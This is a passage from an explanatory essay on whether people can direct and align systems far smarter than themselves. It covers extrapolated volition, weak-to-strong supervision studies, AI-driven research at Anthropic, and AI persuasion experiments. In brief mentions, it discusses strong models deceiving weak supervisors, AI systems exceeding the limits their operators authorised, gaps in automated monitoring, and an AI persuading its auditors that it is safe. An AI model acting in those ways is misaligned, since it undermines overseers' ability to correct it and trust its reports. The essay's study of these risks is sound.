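where φ(y | x) is the probability that x corresponds to y, and the sum covers all the old states. To choose these probabilities, de Blanc looks for the translation that makes each picture best at predicting what the other predicts.

He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five places. A computer search for a good translation matched the old ends to the new ends almost perfectly and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. So the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If it had valued the two old middle places at 10 and 20, it would value the new one at about 15.

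De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models. The two models of the world it worked on were also nearly the same, and nobody would expect a gerbil's model to match a central bank's so closely.

A person's concept may also match nothing in the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) considers someone who cares whether ghosts are happy. An AI that used her picture of the world to help her would be working from a mistake, and one that used a more accurate picture would find no ghosts in it. The second AI could easily persuade her that the ghosts were happy, but she wants them to be happy, not just to believe that they are.

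Wentworth argues that the problem is general, because people care about things like trees and other people, which they infer from the light that reaches their eyes. Many of these concepts would probably survive in a stronger mind. Even an alien with very different concepts could notice the pattern we call "tree", because it occurs all over the Earth and examining one tree tells you something about others.

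People have coped with losing concepts before. Suppose a woman lights incense so that her grandmother's ghost will be at peace, and then stops believing in ghosts. She might keep lighting it to remember her grandmother or because she likes the smell, or she might stop and not miss it. Losing the belief would be much harder if she had always told the truth and looked after her brothers because she thought her ancestors were watching. She would have to work out why those things mattered, and she might not trust her first answer. An AI trying to help her then couldn't look up her real preference, because she wouldn't have one yet.

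Superintelligence could create situations that everyday concepts don't clearly cover. Almost everyone wants to survive, for example, but people have not yet had to decide exactly what they mean by surviving. If a machine scanned someone's brain, destroyed it and ran a perfect digital copy, some people would say that the person had survived and others that the machine had killed them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

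The best-known proposal for dealing with these problems is to follow people's extrapolated preferences. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Someone who hands Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to have box B.

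Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to everyone at once. A superintelligence would do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act only where these improved wishes agreed. A strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement wouldn't be decided by majority vote.

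The proposal covers people's mistakes about themselves as well as mistakes about boxes. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. An AI that could examine Fred's brain might find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is an excuse. If Fred would be horrified by the murder once his hatred faded, his volition doesn't include killing Steve.

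Yudkowsky describes three things that could make a volition hard to act on, which he calls spread, muddle and distance. There is spread if nobody can predict what Fred would want, perhaps because it depends on chance. There is muddle if Fred would refuse a banana when offered one but complain if he didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. He would accept the point about the diamond immediately, but at a great enough distance he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

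Distance matters most for the gerbil analogy. To deal with it, Yudkowsky suggests treating prohibitions differently from instructions. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks that would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. An AI should therefore be slow to do what people's distant selves would ask for, but pay close attention to anything they would forbid. Later in the essay, he decided that this rule might be a choice for people's volition rather than part of the starting design.

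Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the CEV proposal, says the AI should act on the wishes people share and leave them to decide where they disagree. If nearly everyone wants to avoid being eaten but people disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should stop anything from eating people and leave the toppings to them. The article also warns that CEV is much too difficult a goal for the first superintelligence.

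One attraction of CEV is that it would let people outgrow their mistakes. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. With CEV, they could have left room for their descendants to want something else. But the lack of glorious deaths would have horrified the Greeks if they had inspected the planned future before allowing it, and without an inspection, a technical error might have turned the world into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one person see the plan and answer only yes or no, which would stop the designers from adjusting it to suit themselves, but a Greek inspector would probably still have said no.

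An inspector could also approve a terrible plan. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong asks whether a world could look wonderful but be terrible by human standards in a way that nobody could describe to us. This seems possible at first sight, because an AI can describe only a limited number of things to people, and fewer without changing their values. If every terrible world had a fault that a critic could explain, people could protect themselves by asking other AI systems to look for faults, but nobody has shown that every terrible world has one. The danger is greatest with a system that aims for people's approval, since it would have a reason to look for worlds whose faults people couldn't see.

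### A gerbil that understands interest rates

Suppose we tried to extrapolate what a gerbil wants from a central bank. Telling it the facts wouldn't help, because it has no concept of money. Somebody would have to give it language, arithmetic, a sense of the future and some attitude to strangers. Higher interest rates tend to help savers and hurt borrowers, and the gerbil's existing preferences, such as liking sunflower seeds, don't determine which group it would favor. Whoever gave it the new attitudes would therefore largely determine which policy it preferred.

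A gerbil improved enough to judge monetary policy would no longer be the same gerbil. It might still like seeds, but asking its opinion would be more like consulting an economist than the original animal. So it is hard to see why its answer should count as what the original gerbil wants.

Yudkowsky describes a similar difficulty by imagining Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asking what kind of AI he would want. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and the different versions of Fred that might result would probably design different AIs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them.

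The number of possible results could grow quickly. If improving a mind took 20 steps, and each step could reasonably go either of two ways, there would be

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

possible improved minds. If nearly all of them gave the same answer, it would be some evidence that the answer came from the original mind. But they might also agree because the same teacher had taught them all.

An improved mind might not even wish the original well. One reader of Arbital mentions an objection by the philosopher David Sobel, that an ideal adviser might find its original self's life so inferior to its own that it would recommend death. A gerbil given a central banker's mind might feel that way about life in a tank, even if the actual gerbil was content. The reader suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the original could have gained with enough time and resources. Fred could learn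 a great deal under that rule, while the gerbil could learn where its owner keeps the seeds but could never understand interest rates.

CEV would base a superintelligence's goals on the extrapolated preferences of humans, but not those of gerbils. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals, including that they might turn out to have "really damn weird preferences", such as becoming god-emperors and ruling over other suffering animals. Animals would count only as far as improved humans cared about them.

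Humans may have a better claim than gerbils to remain the same individuals after their minds are improved. A five-year-old may grow up to run a central bank and share none of her earlier opinions, but her parents wouldn't say that someone had replaced her. She changed gradually, and many of the changes came from her own choices. People could likewise become wiser in small steps and decide at each stage whether to continue.

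People also have preferences about how they change. Many would like to be better informed or less easily angered, and Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to follow such wishes. A gerbil has no wish to become wiser, so no one can tell from the gerbil which changes would be improvements. The objection therefore seems much stronger against extrapolating gerbils than against extrapolating people.

Gradual change doesn't fully remove the objection. Someone could agree to a thousand small changes in her character and end up as a person she would once have despised. Even if she chose every step, she might have approved other steps just as readily and become someone quite different. The further the extrapolation goes, the less her present wishes determine where it ends.

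An AI might not need to go so far if it can leave choices open. Parents don't have to guess what a five-year-old will think about pensions. They can feed her, send her to school and stop her from starting fires, and she can decide for herself later. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that when humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should wait for those decisions. He would like it to set a few background rules that people can learn and understand, rather than arrange every detail of their lives.

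People might lose very little by waiting. At the rate at which galaxies are moving out of reach, a thousand years of thought would lose about one in five million of them. But some choices can't wait. If a company could create a trillion digital minds tomorrow, somebody would have to decide whether to allow it, even though people might have no settled opinion. Waiting also helps only those who can learn, and a gerbil's descendants would be no closer to understanding interest rates after a thousand years.

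Alternatively, there may be moral facts that a superintelligence could discover without asking anyone. Conitzer thinks people who believe in such facts may feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he points out that the right thing to do might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard. A system that did this would be following morality while ignoring what people wanted. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence very well could require solving every problem in philosophy, though a reasonably good solution might require less, as is often the case with hard problems in computing.

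### One's own life and the rest of the world

A gerbil wants food, a burrow and no predators. A superintelligence could provide all three no matter how much smarter it was than the gerbil, because they concern the gerbil's own life. But a gerbil has no preferences about how a city should be run, so its preferences can't guide the superintelligence on that question.

Suppose the gerbil cares only about the state of its tank. De Blanc's kind of translation would then give each policy the city might adopt the value of the tank state it leads to. A policy that made the owner homeless would score badly. Two interest rates that left the tank warm and the food bowl full would score the same, even if one of them put thousands of people out of work. We could therefore use the gerbil's preferences to rule out some policies, but not to choose among the rest.

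Weaker minds can have firm preferences about enormous events. As Yudkowsky points out, Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

Humans have many more preferences about the world than gerbils do. An Arbital reader argues that there might easily be enough resources for everyone to live a happy, normal life, but that many people also care about what happens in the world as a whole. Those broader preferences are harder to satisfy together because they compete for resources.

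Some human preferences would be much easier to honour than others.

| What someone wants | What it concerns | Whether a superintelligence could honour it |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid hunger and pain | Her own life | Yes |
| To survive | Her own life | Yes, unless it has to decide whether a copy counts |
| Strangers to be happy | Other people's lives | Yes, if it can tell what makes them happy |
| Forests to remain | The world | Probably, since it could recognise a forest |
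| Other people to need her work | Her own life and the world | Not if AI does everything better |
| A fair society of digital minds | The world | Only if she has some idea of what would be fair |

A preference about the world can still be easy to understand. Wentworth cares about the happiness of people he will never meet, and a superintelligence could act on that by finding out what those people want for themselves. Much of what people want for the world may be like this. Someone who hopes the future goes well probably hopes that nobody in it is starving or afraid.

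Some preferences about one's own life are harder to honour. A surgeon may want to save patients who would have died without her. If machines operate better than she does, an AI could let her treat actors in a pretend hospital, but she would feel cheated if she found out. Animals may want something a little similar, since many will work for food even when the same food is freely available. But an owner can satisfy a gerbil by hiding seeds in the sand, because the gerbil doesn't mind whether its digging is useful to anyone else. People often want their work to be useful to others, so obsolescence could frustrate them in a way that it doesn't frustrate gerbils, even if they had everything else they wanted.

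Wanting to govern oneself is an intermediate case. An AI could let people run their towns and schools. That would satisfy someone who wanted a say in local affairs, but not someone who wanted to understand and help decide where civilisation was going.

Preferences about one's own life can also have very large effects. In Conitzer's story, humans colonised the galaxy to protect some nests on Earth. If an AI had to make people as safe as possible, it could always use another star to reduce some tiny risk. Most people would presumably rather accept a tiny risk than have the AI use the whole universe to protect them, but someone would have to tell the AI that, or it would have to work it out.

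If people asked only for reasonable safety and comfort, their wishes might leave nearly everything undecided. Suppose a superintelligence has to settle 100 independent yes-or-no questions about the future, and people have preferences about 30 of them. The number of futures that would satisfy people completely is

2¹⁰⁰⁻³⁰ = 2⁷⁰,

or about a billion trillion. People would get everything they had asked for, and something other than their preferences would have to settle the other 70 questions. They might come to care about some of those questions too, if the system could explain them and gave people time to think.

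## Evidence on whether people can direct systems better than themselves

Even people with clear preferences need a way to get a more capable system to act on them. Aguirre thinks nobody could keep control of a superintelligence, while the hope that human goals will live on in AI depends on people successfully directing a stronger system at least once. Researchers can't test this on a superintelligence, so they study smaller gaps in capability, such as the one between a small AI model and a larger one.

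### Weak supervisors and strong students

Developers often train AI systems by having people judge their answers. This becomes a problem if a system writes a million lines of code and the judges can't tell whether the code is safe. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, studied the problem by putting a small model in the judges' place. The researchers taught the small model a task using correct answers, then had it answer new questions, and it made mistakes. A much larger model learned the task from those flawed answers, while a copy of the larger model learned it from correct ones. The researchers then calculated how much of the gap the large model had recovered:

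share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a model's accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy. If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student 75 per cent and the copy 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students usually did better than their supervisors. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 got close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the researchers also trained it to favor its own answers where they differed from the supervisor's. But students did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to how developers train chatbots, and usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

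A student can beat its supervisor because it already knows a lot from its earlier training. A fluent Italian speaker who gets an Italian worksheet full of mistakes can still work out what the exercise is and do it properly. The supervisor only has to indicate the task, but it does have to be right more often than chance. Suppose a student has to decide which of two rules its supervisor is trying to teach, and each of the supervisor's answers independently has a probability p of being right. The number of answers the student needs is roughly proportional to

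1 / (2p − 1)².

To teach a student the same rule, a supervisor who is right 51 per cent of the time has to give about a hundred times as many answers as one who is right 60 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, no number of answers is enough, and below that, more answers make the student more confident in the wrong rule. People might be right less than half the time if the best plans looked bad to them.

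Later studies have looked at when the method fails. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a 2025 study of a small artificial problem, found that a student with 75 examples learned its supervisor's answers perfectly, mistakes included, and did hardly any better than the supervisor on new questions. With 2,000 examples, it overtook the supervisor. The method works best if the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, because a supervisor that always makes the same mistake teaches the student a wrong rule. Two equally accurate supervisors could therefore have very different effects, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) recommends choosing supervisors "by what the student inherits".

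*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well a student can do. Under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them.

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student copies its supervisor exactly, the disagreement is zero and the upper limit on the student's error is 0.20, the same as the supervisor's error. The paper therefore warns against training the student for too long on the supervisor's answers.

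So a student can only outperform its supervisor by disagreeing with it. This isn't a problem in an experiment, because the researchers have the correct answers and can check who was right. Without those answers, a supervisor couldn't easily tell whether a student disagreed because it had more knowledge or because it had a different goal.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) goes further by letting the strong model identify questions on which it doesn't need its supervisor's answers. This improved results in the paper's experiments but gives the supervisor less influence. According to the paper, the method might not be fully reliable, because other researchers have found that strong models can deceive weak ones. The paper also notes that its strong and weak models differed only in size, while future systems may be better at reasoning and planning too.

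Supervisors may also have to judge things unlike anything they have seen. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors and tries to identify the reliable ones. This approach helped most when the questions differed from those in training, but it requires at least one supervisor to be reliable on the new questions. Perhaps no person would be reliable if a superintelligence asked how to govern a trillion digital minds.

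The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is large in computing power but small compared with the gap in the gerbil analogy. Both models learned from human writing and can attempt the same questions. A gerbil can't understand a question about interest rates, so its answers would be no better than chance, and even the most capable model couldn't learn anything from them. The experiments are therefore encouraging about AI systems that are somewhat better than people at tasks people understand, but they provide little evidence about tasks people can't understand at all.

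### Whether human help still helps

People might also direct a stronger system by working alongside it and correcting its mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. At that margin, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of results from the better partner alone, rather than the 50th.

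Combining people with AI tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy, an AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Josh Clark, 2024) describes another experiment, in which an AI detected fake reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent. Giving people the final decision lowered accuracy to 69 per cent, below that of the AI alone.

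People lower an AI's accuracy when they overturn more of its correct decisions than its mistakes. For example, if an AI judges 730 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and the total falls to 690 after people overturn 200 of its decisions, they must have overturned 120 correct decisions and only 80 mistakes. Improving on the AI's decisions gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate. An AI with 99 per cent accuracy makes ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Someone who caught all ten but also overturned one in fifty of the correct decisions would reduce accuracy to about 98 per cent.

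Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies from January 2020 to June 2023, when most AI systems were much weaker than today's. But a later trial in medicine had a similar result. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors might have done better with practice, since many had little experience with the model.

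Teams of people and computers once beat chess engines playing alone, and their history shows how human help can stop being useful. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to beat teams that included grandmasters. They were very good at getting the engines to look more deeply at the positions that mattered. Engines then had weaknesses that a person could learn to recognise. As engines lost those weaknesses, people who overruled them were more often wrong.

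It's hard to prove that people now add nothing to a chess engine's play. Correspondence chess lets players use engines and take days over each move, but nearly all top-level games end in draws, so a person who still helped slightly would have few chances to show it.

The difference between people and engines in ordinary play is easier to measure. Chess players have ratings, and if one player's rating is D points lower than another's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

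1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A chess player rated 800 Elo points below an opponent would expect to score about one point in every 101 games. The best engines are roughly that far ahead of the best humans, though this comparison is approximate because they seldom play each other. The gerbil analogy therefore comes close to describing people's position within chess.

But people still decide what chess engines do. A parent can tell an engine to play badly so that a child can win, even though the parent's advice about how to win would be useless to the engine. This is the best existing evidence that people can direct a system far better than themselves. It is limited evidence, though, because a chess engine has no aims outside the game and doesn't know that anyone could switch it off.

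### Who directs AI research

AI research is a less tidy test than chess because researchers have to decide what to work on as well as how to do it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At least 90 per cent was at level 3 (where Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction) or above, and none was at level 5.

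Anthropic used Claude to help measure how automated its own work was, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The ratings might be accurate, but nobody outside the company could check them against the original records.

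Human supervision is also limited in places. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Automated monitors check every action and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to people. So people see roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and can't easily find out what the monitors have missed.

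Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do research without human direction. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1, both clear rejections.

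The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas also resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped promising ideas after small, unconvincing tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Other AI models reviewed the drafts and found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

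This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because someone can hand over a quarter of the tasks in a project and still choose the project. It suggests that in mid-2026 people were still contributing judgement about which questions and results mattered. However, Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but companies have since released stronger models. The agents do better when a computer can score the results. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which agents outperformed human experts at using weak models to train stronger ones, so AI may help people with the supervision problem itself.

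Even judgement may not remain a human strength for long. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested a model on 129 cases from the company's own research, and in 64 per cent of them the model proposed a better next step than the researcher had taken. But Anthropic had chosen cases in which the researcher took a detour, so the result doesn't show that the model would usually choose better.

The newest figures come from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration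 to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Its estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to judge a similar question, partly because people struggle to estimate such things accurately. If the employees were right, most of their extra output did not speed up progress on the benchmarks.

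METR found that people were still in control of the research, and that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions alone. It also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. One reason to expect this is that people are slow. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic report which found that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, so an agent that never had to wait could do up to five times as much. A company facing competition would have a strong reason to remove the waiting, which is when people do much of their directing. The staff in these studies can at least still read the code and argue about the results, as a business owner can with a gifted employee. OpenAI's systems have nevertheless sometimes gone beyond the limits their operators authorised, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says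 Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### When AI changes what people want

AI can also influence the people who are supposed to direct it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The results below compare each group with participants who chatted about a non-political topic.

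| Persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

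AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants £1 each and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So its advantage came from something people understand well, unlike the laser pointer that fooled the cats. A superintelligence might be able to persuade people in ways they couldn't recognise, but this experiment gives no evidence either way.

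People can be misled without encountering anything incomprehensible, though. Participants could hardly tell which of their partner's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Suppose a town of 1,000 voters is deciding whether to build an airport, with 450 in favour and 550 against. In the experiments, 48 per cent of people who opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. If the AI argued for the airport with every voter, and nobody already in favour changed sides, 264 opponents would switch and the airport would win with 714 votes. If the AI argued against the airport and was just as persuasive, 216 supporters would switch and the airport would lose with 234 votes. Either way, the town would do what a large majority wanted, but the result would depend on which side the AI took.

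This is why preferences that an AI has shaped are poor evidence that people are directing it. People may get what they want because the system followed their wishes or because it shaped what they wanted. To tell which, we have to ask whether the system would have acted differently if people had started out wanting something else. In the airport example, it wouldn't have. A superintelligence could satisfy every human preference this way without taking any direction from humans.

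Teachers, friends and newspapers shape people's preferences too, and learning something from an AI doesn't make a preference worthless. A voter might want to close a bridge because an AI correctly told her that it was about to collapse. She is still directing the outcome, because she decided based on that fact and her own concern for safety. If she had heard only arguments the AI selected, and half of them were false, her decision would be much weaker evidence of what she cares about.

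The effects of a single conversation mostly wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders, or any effect on donations. A town could therefore partly protect itself by waiting a few months between the conversations and the vote, and by letting people hear an AI argue each side. These measures might not help if people talked to the same system every day, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

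The experiments also used paid participants who had agreed to chat with strangers, and the researchers told the AI what to argue for. So the experiments partly measured the power of whoever writes the instructions. But as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a system with aims of its own could use the same ability on the people who audit it. An auditor might approve a system because it had persuaded her that it was safe, and developers who trained the next version on her judgements would then be training it partly on what the system had persuaded her to believe.
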